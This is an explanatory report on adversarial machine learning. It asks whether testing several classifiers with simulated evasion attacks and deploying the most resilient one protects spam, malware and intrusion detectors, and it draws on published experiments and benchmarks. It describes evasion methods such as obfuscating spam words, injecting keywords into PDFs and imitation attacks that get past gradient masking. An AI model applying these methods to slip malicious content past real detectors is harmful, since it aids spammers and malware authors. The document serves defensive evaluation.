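# Classifier diversity as a defence against evasion: testing several algorithms with simulated attacks and deploying the most resilient

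## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Classifier diversity is a defence against evasion in which the defender builds several detectors of spam, malware or intrusions with different learning methods, hoping that an input altered to fool one will not fool the rest. In the version this report covers, the defender tests each detector with simulated attacks and deploys the most resilient one. The idea is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against them.

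### Evasion, with a spam filter as the example

A classifier is a trained program that assigns an input to a class. To make a spam filter, a developer collects old messages, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and runs a learning algorithm on them to produce a rule for judging new mail. In the simplest filters, each word has a weight, positive if it appeared mostly in spam and negative if it appeared mostly in ordinary mail, and the filter blocks any message whose weights add up to at least a set threshold. As an example with invented numbers, "prize" might have a weight of 3, "transfer" 2 and "agenda" −2, with a threshold of 4. A message containing "prize" and "transfer" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "agenda" at the bottom, the score drops to 3 and the message gets through, with the offer of a prize still visible to the reader.

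That is an evasion attack, in which someone alters an input after training so that the classifier mislabels it. OWASP's *Threats through use*, part of a security guide for developers, gives the same example of an e-mail worded to get past a spam detector. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek with demonstrating evasion attacks on linear spam filters in 2004.

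Evasion also works against commercial products. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the security firm Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered an antivirus product from the vendor Cylance. The researchers found character sequences that the model strongly associated with harmless files. When they attached these sequences to 384 malicious files, the model classified 84 percent of them as benign. Cylance disputed that this was a "universal bypass" and said it had fixed the flaw soon afterwards.

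Attackers work under limits. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, point out that spam that advertises something must still carry the advertisement after it is altered. Malware must still run. Researchers approximate such limits with an attack budget, the most an attacker may change an input, measured for example by the number of words changed or the distance between the original and altered versions. Let B(x) be the set of all versions of input x that the budget allows. The robust accuracy of a classifier f is the share of test inputs x, with true label y, for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x). When the budget is zero, this equals ordinary accuracy.

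The defender can't try every x′ in a realistic case, so they run a simulated attack, which searches for an x′ that evades the classifier. The resulting estimate of robust accuracy can be too high but never too low, because every evasion the search misses is counted as a success for the classifier. The size of the error depends on the search. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) built two searches for classifiers made of decision trees, a slow one that finds the smallest change that flips the classification and a fast one that isn't guaranteed to find the smallest.

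The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its training data and internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit inputs and see the verdicts. Even so, according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a stand-in classifier, called a surrogate, and develop the attack against that. This relies on transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one classifier also fools another. Researchers used a surrogate to get past the e-mail protection of the security company Proofpoint. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it has to beat.

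One defence is an ensemble, a set of classifiers whose outputs a system combines into one decision. Another is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels so that it learns to classify them correctly. NIST counts adversarial training among the few approaches that have proved resilient, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

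### The procedure

For the spam filter, the proposal comes down to four steps.

1. Train several different algorithms on the same mail: a weighted sum of words, say, a set of decision trees, and a neural network.
2. Fix an attack budget and attack each filter in simulation.
3. Compare how much each one loses.
4. Deploy the best.

The detection rate that remains under attack is the right measure for comparing filters, because the size of the drop can mislead. A filter that falls from 98 percent detection to 70 loses 28 points, while one that falls from 90 to 68 loses only 22, yet the first still catches more spam under attack.

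Discussing the security-evaluation framework of Biggio, Fumera and Roli, Kumar and Mehta describe the core of the proposal, which is that a designer can use simulated attacks to see how a classifier might perform under evasion and so make "a more informed model selection". This assumes that the choice of algorithm matters to the attacker. Sethi and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that a defender's choice of learning strategy can greatly affect how hard evasion is. At this point they offer no measurements, only a hypothetical example in which inputs have N yes-or-no features and an attacker tries combinations at random.

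### Four assumptions

The procedure is worthwhile only if the algorithms have different weaknesses and the simulated attacks resemble the real ones. The algorithms' ranking must also stay the same once attackers adapt to the deployed classifier, and the gain in resilience must justify any lost accuracy and the work of building several systems.

"Different weaknesses" can mean that some algorithms are harder to evade than others, or, more strongly, that they fail on different inputs. Picking the most resilient algorithm requires only the first, but the winner may still be easy to evade. When Kantchelian and colleagues attacked boosted trees and random forests, two popular ways of combining decision trees, on a digit-recognition task, both turned out to be extremely susceptible. The stronger meaning matters to a defender who wants to use several classifiers at once, because an attack that evades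 one may also evade the others. NIST cites several papers in which different models learned overlapping decision boundaries, though the measured rates at which attacks transfer between models vary considerably across studies.

It is doubtful that simulated attacks resemble real ones, because real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. NIST summarises work by Apruzzese and colleagues on a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. This mismatch may not matter, since the defender only needs to rank the candidate classifiers, and either kind of attack will do as a test if both produce the same ranking. But the defender has to check that they do for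 the system at hand, which requires simulating more than one kind of attack.

After deployment, attackers can study, query and copy the chosen classifier. A ranking made with a fixed set of attacks only measures how well each classifier holds up before attackers start adapting to it. Tramèr and colleagues designed adaptive attacks on 13 published defences and beat all 13, even though, according to Hoffman (2021) in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, the developers of each had already tested it against repeated attacks. CSET cites a related finding that programs trained by trial and error against an adaptive opponent in simulated games tended to overfit to that opponent, and a novel attack could still beat them. A defender can partly address this by running adaptive attacks on every candidate before choosing, but that makes the second step of the procedure much more laborious.

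Whether the gain in resilience justifies the loss of accuracy on ordinary spam depends on how much of the incoming spam is altered. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that the accurate filter catches 99 percent of ordinary spam and 20 percent of altered spam, while the resilient one catches 95 and 70 percent. Let a be the altered share of all spam. The resilient filter catches more in total when 0.50a exceeds 0.04(1 − a), which happens once a passes about 7.4 percent. Below that share, it lets through more spam than the accurate filter it replaced. The share can also rise, because spammers will alter more of their messages if they find that it works.

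Hoffman cites experiments by Novo and Morla that show this trade-off in detecting encrypted traffic between malware and the servers that control it. Adversarial training improved the detection of altered traffic but worsened the detection of unaltered traffic. Kantchelian and colleagues, however, hardened a boosted-tree model by adding evading inputs to each round of its training, and report no loss of predictive accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore varies with the method and the task, and the defender has to measure it along with the robustness. The defender also spends effort building candidates that are not deployed.

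### Keep one, let all vote, or choose at random

A defender who has trained several classifiers need not throw all but one away. The same pool supports three policies.

The proposal deploys only the most resilient classifier. Most work on ensembles instead considers keeping all the classifiers and letting them vote, or at least checking whether they agree. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes a scheme by Smutz and Stavrou that treats disagreement among the classifiers as a sign of attempted evasion. According to the paper, an attacker must then fool several diverse models at once. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) lists related designs in which the ensemble rejects suspicious inputs or combines the outputs by a rule chosen for security. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, presents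 voting as a way to prevent model theft that could "potentially" counter evasion as well.

The remaining policy picks a classifier at random for each input, so the attacker cannot know which one will classify it. Security researchers call this a moving target defence. *HybridMTD* describes an early example, MTDeep by Sengupta and colleagues, which randomly selects one of three neural networks for each image. In *StratDef*, Rashid and Such (2022) apply a strategic version to malware detection.

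A success for any one of these does not show that "diversity" itself works, as a small example shows. In the example, a spammer knows three filters, A, B and C, and the policy, but cannot foresee the random draws. The table gives the share of altered spam that the defender catches if the spammer prepares the best single alteration for each message.

| Weak spots in the pool | Keep one | Majority vote | Random choice |
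|---|---|---|---|
| Each filter has its own; no alteration fools two | none | all | two thirds |
| B and C share one; A has none | all, if the defender kept A | none | one third |
| All three share one | none | none | none |

In the top row, the filters are as diverse as possible, but deploying only one gains nothing from that diversity because the spammer only has to beat the filter in service. Voting gains the full benefit. In the middle row, the result is reversed because A is sound, simulated attacks may well reveal this, and B and C would outvote it. An experiment in which a diverse ensemble resists attack therefore does not support deploying its strongest member alone. Finding one resilient algorithm also does not show that an ensemble containing it would be resilient. Choosing a filter at random falls between these two options in both rows, but a spammer can resend the same message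 until it reaches a filter it can beat.

The attack also depends on how the filters are deployed. Against a single filter, the spammer looks for messages that filter misses. If several filters vote, the spammer needs a message that fools a majority, and if one is chosen at random, the spammer does best with an alteration that fools as many of them as possible. Tests of one policy have usually used only the attack suited to it. Using an ensemble does not by itself make evasion hard, since the random forests that Kantchelian and colleagues found so easy to evade are ensembles, though of very similar members.

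### The policy case: Hoffman's 2021 brief

Wyatt Hoffman, a research fellow at CSET, also recommends diversity in a December 2021 policy brief for people who make decisions about cyber defence. He draws on published work and reports no experiments of his own. His main concern is the conflict between accuracy and robustness. An antivirus system might identify 99 percent of malware and still miss malware that is cleverly disguised, and training that removes this weakness may make the system worse at finding malware in general. He doubts that any technique will make these systems foolproof, and one of his four recommendations to government is to "promote resilience through system diversity and redundancy".

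In the same brief, Hoffman notes that security companies already use ensembles of differently trained models, so that if one misses an attack, others may catch it. He warns that this diversity is not enough, because the models "may discover the same spurious correlations". He gives the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. If most of the wolf photographs have snow in them, a second algorithm trained on the same photographs is likely to pick up the same shortcut.

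For that reason he wants defences to differ in more than their learning method. He points to Project Blackfin, from the security company F-Secure, which aims to have several learning agents model different aspects of a network and work together to spot intruders. He suggests that models drawing on different kinds of evidence may be harder to deceive than an ensemble "looking at the same data". He also wants safeguards that involve no machine learning, such as running a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the defender can watch what it does. The brief thus recommends running several different defences together, rather than testing a set of algorithms and keeping the most resilient. It also warns against relying too heavily on such tests, because retraining a system on synthetic attacks may harden it against the wrong ones and leave it more exposed to those it will actually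 meet.

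## Choosing a classifier by simulated attack: the procedure and its results

Developers usually choose between classifiers by cross-validation. They split their labelled data into parts, train on all parts but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every part has been the test set. The average score predicts later performance well as long as later inputs resemble the data already collected. A spam filter's inputs won't, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past it. Cross-validation only reshuffles mail that the developer already has, so two filters can score the same in every round, however many are run, and still perform very differently against altered mail. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) starts from this problem.

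Biggio and colleagues propose that the designer create the missing mail by simulating likely attacks before deployment, rather than waiting for real ones and retraining the filter after each. They expect this to slow the contest between attacker and designer rather than end it, because the attacker will need more time, skill and resources to find a weakness.

### From a description of the attacker to a test set

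The framework begins with a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A spammer's goal is to get malicious inputs accepted as legitimate, while other attackers want to lock out legitimate users or extract confidential information. Some attackers want to target one particular message, and others will settle for any message. An ordinary spammer wants to get as much of their spam through as possible.

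The attacker's knowledge covers five things: the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the classifier uses, such as whether a word occurs), the learning algorithm, the parameters it produced, and any feedback the attacker can get, such as verdicts on trial messages. Biggio and colleagues advise designers to assume that very little of this will stay secret.

Capability covers whether the attacker can tamper with the training data or only with inputs after training, how many inputs they control, and which features they can change and by how much. It also includes the attack budget and limits such as features that can't change independently of each other.

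If the attacker is rational, these descriptions determine the attack strategy, and for a linear filter it is easy to work out. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i is in the message and 0 if it isn't, let wᵢ be the weight of that word, and let w₀ be a constant. The filter computes

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and lets the message through if g(x) is below 0. A spammer who knows the weights and may change up to n_max words wants to make g(x) as small as possible. They go down the list of words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring the sign. They obfuscate each word in the message that counts towards spam (writing "pr1ze" for "prize", say) and insert each missing word that counts against it, until they run out of changes. No other set of n_max changes lowers the score further. For a linear filter and a budget counted in words, the simulation therefore measures robust accuracy exactly, without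 the overestimate that an incomplete search produces.

Next, the designer builds a test set that mixes altered and unaltered inputs. Let t be 1 if the attacker has altered an input and 0 if not. The distribution of inputs x with label y is then

p(x | y) = p(x | y, t = 1) · p(t = 1 | y) + p(x | y, t = 0) · p(t = 0 | y)

To draw a test input, a program picks a label y and then a value for t. If t = 1, it takes an altered input from the simulation; otherwise, it takes an unaltered one from the collected data. For spam, p(t = 1 | y) is the share of spam that is altered, which determined the break-even point in the earlier example of the accurate and the resilient filter. Setting this probability to 1 tests the case in which spammers alter every message.

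Finally, the designer tests each classifier at increasing budgets and plots its performance against the budget. At a budget of zero, the curve shows the ordinary score, the only point on the curve that cross-validation can measure. The rest of the curve shows how quickly the classifier degrades.

### Two filters with the same score

Suppose two linear filters each give a spam message a score of +3 and block anything above 0. Filter A has a weight of 4 on one word in the message and 0.5 on each of four others, with a constant of −3. Filter B has a weight of 1.2 on each of the five words and the same constant. The table shows the scores as the spammer obfuscates the words one at a time, starting with the highest-weighted.

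| Words obfuscated | Score from filter A | Score from filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −0.6 |

An attacker can evade filter A by obfuscating one word but must obfuscate three to evade filter B. Both filters block the unaltered message by the same margin, so testing them on unaltered mail would not reveal this difference.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, describe two measures from earlier work that capture the difference. One is the hardness of evasion, the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious input past the classifier, averaged over all malicious inputs. For this single message it is 1 for A and 3 for B. The other, weight evenness, requires only the weights. Sort the d weights by size, ignoring the sign, and let Sₖ be the share of the total that the k largest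 weights hold. Then

E = 2/(d − 1) · (d − S₁ − S₂ − … − S_d)

This equals 1 if all weights are the same size and 0 if one word holds all the weight. Filter B scores 1 and filter A about 0.42. Weight evenness is a shortcut for estimating a linear classifier's security against evasion. For classifiers in general, Zhang and colleagues know of no way to estimate this security without simulating attacks.

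Developers often keep only the most informative words, which makes a filter faster and may not affect its accuracy, but can make it easier to evade. If filter B kept just two of its five words, with a weight of 3 on each, the message would still score +3. But obfuscating one word would lower the score to 0, and the message would get through. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which feature selection had this effect.

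One method is to choose the features that maximise G + λS, where G is the classifier's performance when it isn't under attack, S is how hard it is to evade, and λ is the weight the designer gives to security. A designer could rank whole algorithms by the same formula. The formula doesn't give the value of λ, which depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do.

### The spam experiment

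Biggio and colleagues tried their framework on TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate e-mails and 50,199 spam e-mails. They took the earliest 20,000 e-mails, trained on the first 10,000 of these and tested on the rest. In their scenario, a designer chooses between two linear classifiers. A linear support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary between the classes as far as it can from the nearest training examples, while logistic regression fits the weights so that the score corresponds to a probability of spam. The designer also chooses a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words, which makes eight candidates.

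The simulated spammer knows every weight and the threshold, and alters all the spam in the test set. To compare the filters, Biggio and colleagues plotted the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail wrongly blocked, and measured the area under the curve. They counted only the part of the curve where a filter wrongly blocks at most 10 percent of legitimate mail, because losing a real message does much more harm than receiving a spam message.

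Without an attack, the eight models performed almost equally well, so ordinary tests would have given a designer little reason to choose one over another. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words performed best at every attack budget, so Biggio and colleagues recommend it. Choosing it does not reduce accuracy on unaltered mail, where it did as well as the others.

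The experiment supports the proposal about as well as one experiment can. Choosing the best filter forced the simulated spammer to change more words, but the spammer could still evade all eight filters completely. Each model's score dropped to zero once the spammer had changed between 30 and 50 words, and a spammer can paste that many below an advertisement without spoiling it. The simulation may exaggerate the danger, because a real spammer wouldn't know exactly which words to use and would probably need more of them.

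The candidates were also rather similar, since both algorithms produce a weighted sum of words. The models differed in vocabulary as well as in learning method. The ranking comes from a single split of one collection, so a different classifier might rank first on another year's mail. Biggio and colleagues point out that an empirical evaluation depends on its data, and that their framework gives only general guidance on simulating attacks for a particular application.

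The paper applies the same steps to a biometric login system and to a network intrusion detector whose training data an attacker can contaminate. For the intrusion detector, the setting that performed slightly better without an attack did worse than the alternative once about 1 percent of the training data came from the attacker. The designer would have to accept slightly lower performance in normal use to gain security.

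### Tree ensembles came last on digits and first on malware

Kantchelian and colleagues compared a broader range of algorithms. They trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, picked 100 test images that all seven classified correctly, and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make each model misclassify it. They measured the size of a change in four ways: the number of pixels changed, the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the largest change to any one pixel.

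Boosted trees and random forests came last on all four measures, although they were among the most accurate models, with test errors of 0.25 and 0.20 percent. The RBF-SVM, an SVM with a curved boundary, seemed the hardest to evade. Its test error was 0.25 percent, so choosing it over the random forest would mean one extra mistake in 1,990 test images.

Two versions of logistic regression in the same comparison behaved like filters A and B. Both had a test error of 1.5 percent, but the version whose training concentrates the weight on a few pixels was significantly easier to evade than the version that spreads it out.

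The bottom of this ranking is more reliable than the top. Kantchelian and colleagues had an exact search for both the trees and the linear models, so a weaker attack can't explain why the trees ranked below the linear models. For the RBF-SVM and the neural network, they had only a best-effort search, which may have missed smaller changes. Part of the SVM's lead could therefore come from a weaker attack.

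Their hardened version of the boosted trees overtook the RBF-SVM in resilience when they counted changed pixels, the same measure they had used to harden it. On the other three measures, hardening made the trees easier to evade.

Boosted trees came first on Windows malware. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same data, drawn from a collection of about 750,000 programs. They then altered 5,000 test programs without breaking them, by overwriting a header that Windows no longer needs or by injecting new content, sometimes several megabytes. The attacks used no inside knowledge of the detectors and could query a detector up to 500 times per program. The researchers combined each detector's results across all attack budgets into a robustness score between 0 and 1. The table shows this score for the six detectors without special protection. It also shows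 their F1 score on unaltered programs, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | How it works | F1 without attack | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Boosted trees on features designed by experts | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | Neural network reading about 100 KB of the file | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | Neural network reading about 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.18 |
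| NGramConv | Neural network reading about 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | Neural network treating the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| AvastConv | Neural network reading about 500 KB | 0.78 | 0.01 |

This result supports the procedure more strongly than the spam experiment does, because the boosted trees and MalConv were practically tied on unaltered programs but showed a very large difference under the simulated attack. The more resilient classifier also kept its lead on programs collected up to five years after the training data.

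The table is weaker evidence that one family of algorithms is the safe choice. It contains only one detector with expert features, and the five neural networks range from 0.01 to 0.79. BBDnn, the best of the five, scores about the same as the trees. It reads only a small part of each file, and much of what the attacker injects may lie outside that part. A designer who rejected all neural networks because of MalConv would have missed BBDnn.

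The other 24 detectors are versions of these networks with a mathematical guarantee against small changes. Attacking them directly would have taken too long to compute, so Ponte and colleagues tested them with programs they had altered to fool other detectors. This probably overstates the resilience of the guaranteed models, yet the best of them scored only 0.62.

The features probably explain why tree ensembles did so badly on digits and so well on malware. On the digits, each pixel was a feature that the attacker could set to any value. A malware detector with expert features first reduces the file to a list of measurements, such as the functions it imports. In his lecture slides *Pick Two*, Demetrio, one of the researchers behind the malware benchmark, explains that this step discards most of the changes an attacker makes by overwriting bytes. He adds that injecting whole sections copied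 from harmless programs defeats feature-based detectors too. That is hard to reconcile with a robustness score of 0.80 under attacks that include such injections, and suggests that the score depends heavily on how the researchers set up the attack.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) has a more direct test of what features contribute. The experiment ran eight attacks on 200 malware samples against each of several detectors, including a k-nearest-neighbours classifier (k-NN), which gives a program the label of the most similar programs in its training data. With the same expert features as in the malware benchmark, k-NN failed against every attack. With a different, manually designed set of features, its robustness was 93.5 percent. A designer who compared algorithms only on the first set of features would have discarded k-NN without learning that the features caused the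 failure.

### No family wins on every dataset

Many detectors of phishing, fraud and intrusions work on tabular data, in which each input is a row of named values, such as the length of a web address or the number of packets in a connection. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared five neural network designs for such data on five tasks. The attack it used combines two searches. One follows the slope of the classifier's error, and the other repeatedly varies the most successful alterations to find better ones. An alteration counts only if the result is still a possible input. For example, a web address can't be shorter than the host name it contains.

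The table lists the best design for each task and the percentage of inputs it still classified correctly under attack. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only inputs that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or loan applications that the lender should reject.

| Task | Best with ordinary training | Best with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | TabTransformer and STG, 95.3 | RLN, 97.1 |
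| Credit scoring | STG, 53.6 | TabTransformer, 70.3 |
| Malware | TabNet, 97.0 | TabNet, 99.0 |
| Phishing addresses | STG, 58.0 | TabNet, 91.8 |
| Survival in intensive care | RLN, 60.9 | RLN, 66.6 |

With ordinary training, STG, a network that learns which features to ignore, was first or joint first on three tasks. Adversarial training changed the winner on three of the five. After adversarial training, TabNet was the best design on malware and phishing addresses, but it caught none of the credit cases and only 0.2 percent of the botnet traffic, even without an attack. A designer therefore could not have relied on TabNet's phishing results when choosing a botnet detector.

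Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. With ordinary training, the five designs caught 92.5 to 94.4 percent of phishing addresses when there was no attack, but only 8.9 to 58.0 percent under attack. Ordinary tests became a better guide after adversarial training. Among the credit-scoring models, the correlation between performance with and without an attack rose from 0.15 to 0.76.

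In the malware task, the simulation gave the designer almost no basis for choosing, because all five designs scored at least 93 percent under attack with ordinary training. Inputs in this task have more than 24,000 features, most of them interdependent, and Simonetto and colleagues count every alteration that breaks a constraint as a failed attack. The high scores may therefore reflect how hard it is to construct a valid alteration in this format. Several malware detectors scored much lower when Ponte and colleagues attacked them with actual program files.

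Simonetto and colleagues tested tree ensembles only on unaltered inputs, so their benchmark doesn't show how these compare with neural networks under attack. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) includes XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees, and still ranks STG as the most robust conventional model and TabNet as the least. It also tests newer candidates called foundation models, which developers train in advance on many datasets so that they can classify new data without further training. These generally had the best overall score on unaltered inputs but were generally more vulnerable to attack than the best conventional models.

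The most robust classifier also depended on the dataset in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026). Classifiers that judge an input by its similarity to training examples were more robust than a neural network on a phishing dataset and a bank-marketing dataset, but the neural network was clearly more robust on a third dataset, Adult. The researchers have not yet investigated why. They calculated each accuracy figure only over the altered inputs that satisfied the dataset's constraints, so the figures for different models may not cover exactly the same inputs.

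*Boundary on the Table* (2025) tests an attack that uses only a classifier's decisions. The attack often succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against simple classifiers, ensembles and neural networks, and it evaded a decision tree 98 percent of the time on a dataset of forest types. The paper also compares several attacks on classifiers of credit-card applications. Black-box attacks evaded one decision tree 32 percent of the time and another 96 percent of the time. The two trees also differed in ordinary accuracy, at 85 and 77 percent, so the gap in evasion rates may come from the trees, the attacks or both.

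A designer therefore has to run the simulated attacks on their own data, with the features and training method that the deployed system will use, rather than look up the most resilient algorithm in someone else's comparison.

### What the winner costs in ordinary accuracy

Choosing the most resilient classifier lost no accuracy on unaltered inputs in the spam and Windows malware experiments, and very little on the digits. The loss was larger in a comparison averaged over more datasets. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) compares six classifiers on 27 tabular datasets, under an attack that keeps each altered input within the region between its nearest training examples. When the attack used the three nearest examples, logistic regression was the most accurate, at 68.4 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for XGBoost. On unaltered inputs, XGBoost scored 83.4 percent and logistic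 regression 79.5 percent.

By the same break-even calculation, if attackers alter a share a of all inputs, logistic regression makes fewer mistakes than XGBoost when 0.051a exceeds 0.039(1 − a), that is, when a is above about 43 percent. Below that, choosing the most resilient algorithm leads to more mistakes overall. This counts every mistake equally, but a missed attack may well do more damage than a false alarm, which would lower the threshold. The choice also depends on the attack. k-NN came last with 43.6 percent under the looser limit, but first with 75.7 percent when the attack could use only the single nearest example.

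*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* lists several detectors that withstood all eight attacks, but how well they separated malicious programs from harmless ones varied with the algorithm. A random forest had an AUC of 95.2 percent, where AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random malicious program a higher score than a random harmless one. A neural network reached only 85.5 percent. With adversarial training instead of the special feature selection that made it fully robust, the random forest had an AUC of 97.6 percent, so complete resistance to these attacks lowered its AUC by about 2 points.

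A high detection rate under attack can also hide a high rate of false alarms. After adversarial training, TabNet caught the most phishing addresses under attack, 91.8 percent. But the more detailed results of Simonetto and colleagues show that its accuracy on unaltered addresses fell from 94.6 to 70.0 percent, because it had started to flag most addresses. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 59 percent of legitimate ones. STG caught nearly as many phishing addresses under attack, 90.0 percent, and its accuracy on unaltered addresses fell only from 92.0 to 86.2 percent.

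Ranking candidates only by their detection rate under attack favours classifiers that flag too much, since a classifier that flags everything can't be evaded but is useless. Biggio and colleagues avoided this problem by ignoring any performance that required blocking more than 10 percent of legitimate mail. For the six detectors without special protection, Ponte and colleagues set thresholds so that each raised false alarms on 1 percent of harmless programs. They left the 24 guaranteed models unchanged, because a new threshold might have interfered with the guarantee, and relied on the F1 score to penalise any extra false alarms.

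## How the choice of simulated attack changes the winner

Holding the false alarm rate constant stops a classifier from winning by flagging too much. But a classifier can still win undeservedly if the simulated attack happens to work poorly against it, as an early comparison of malware detectors shows.

### Neural networks and malicious PDF files

In a 2013 experiment reported in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked three kinds of detector for malicious PDF files. They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, trained the detectors on a random half and tested them on the other half, and repeated this five times. The detectors classified each file only by how often it contained each of about 100 keywords, which name the kinds of object in a PDF.

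The detectors were a linear SVM, an SVM with a curved boundary, and a small neural network. Biggio and colleagues set each to raise false alarms on 0.5 percent of harmless files, then measured how much malware got through as the attacker added more keywords, up to 50. The attacker could not remove keywords because removing an object from a PDF is likely to corrupt the file.

The attack used gradient descent. At each step, it calculated how fast the detector's score would change with each keyword count (the gradient, or slope) and made the change that lowered the score fastest. It stopped when a step no longer lowered the score noticeably. For a linear SVM, the slope is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword until that keyword's count reached a cap, then moved on to the next. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM. The SVM with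 a curved boundary was harder to evade, and the neural network seemed much more robust than either.

A defender following the procedure would have deployed the neural network. But for most malicious files, the attack on the network had stopped after a few steps, because the score barely changed. The network's score is

g = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

where s is a weighted sum calculated inside the network. The slope of g is the slope of s multiplied by g(1 − g). When s is 0, this factor is 0.25. When s is 10, meaning that the network is almost certain the file is malicious, the factor is about 0.000045. Lowering s from 10 to 9 would be real progress towards evasion, but the score only drops from 0.99995 to 0.99988, so the search gives up.

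Biggio and colleagues then changed the attack so that it also imitated harmless files. The new attack minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/b)

where the sum runs over n known harmless files xᵢ, k is a function that is largest when x is close to xᵢ, b sets how close counts as close, and λ is the weight given to imitation. Setting λ to 0 gives the original attack. Where the score is flat, the first term gives the search no direction, but the second still pulls the file towards regions full of harmless files, where the score does eventually fall.

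With imitation, the attack evaded the neural network and the curved SVM much more often. It did worse against the linear SVM, because imitation takes a less direct route and uses more of the budget. Testing only without imitation therefore overrates the neural network, while the linear SVM is overrated if every test uses imitation. A fair comparison has to run both attacks and score each detector on the more damaging one.

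Hiding the detector's internals wouldn't have helped much. When the simulated attacker had to train a surrogate on just 100 files labelled by the detector, the original attack succeeded only slightly less often.

### Gradient masking

Researchers call this effect gradient masking. A classifier appears robust because the attack's search has no useful slope to follow. In the PDF experiment, this was a side effect of how the network calculates its score, but it can also result from a deliberately added defence.

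Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for gradient masking in nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted that year. All nine came with evidence that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value in an image with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attack has no slope to follow. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80 percent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues got the same figure with the developers' attack. They then built an attack that runs each image through the real classifier but calculates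 the slope from a smooth approximation of the encoding. This lowered accuracy to 30 percent, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50 percent. A defender who relied on the developers' attack would have chosen the classifier with the encoding, even though it was easier to evade.

In the developers' own tests, images altered to fool a different classifier lowered the accuracy of theirs to 67 percent. These images did more damage than the white-box attack, which should have been stronger.

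Randomness can also mask the gradient, which matters when the classifier is chosen at random. An attack that calculates the gradient once is fitted to one random draw and may fail on the next. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over many draws. One defence they attacked randomly switches off parts of a neural network, and its developers had tested it with a single-step attack. Averaging over ten draws at every step reduced its accuracy to 0 percent.

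Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers are the extreme case. A tree checks conditions such as whether a keyword occurs more than three times, and its score stays constant until the result of a check changes. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't start. If a designer attacked every candidate by gradient descent, a tree's measured robust accuracy would equal its ordinary accuracy. Yet when Kantchelian and colleagues used an exact search to attack tree ensembles on handwritten digits, the ensembles were the easiest to evade of all the models tested. Biggio and colleagues suggest that something like their imitation term could guide a search against trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, but they did not try it.

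Attacks that don't use gradients avoid part of the problem. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, point out that in cryptology, a system that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one. This can fail for classifiers because the usual white-box attacks depend on the gradient and many black-box attacks don't.

Black-box attacks also have weaknesses. A form of gradient masking can also defeat attacks that query the classifier for its scores. Attacks that use only the predicted labels may do poorly against classifiers with a random element. Using the same black-box attack on every candidate therefore does not guarantee that the test is equally hard for each.

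Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons:

- One large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random changes evade the classifier where the gradient search does not.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Some inputs survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

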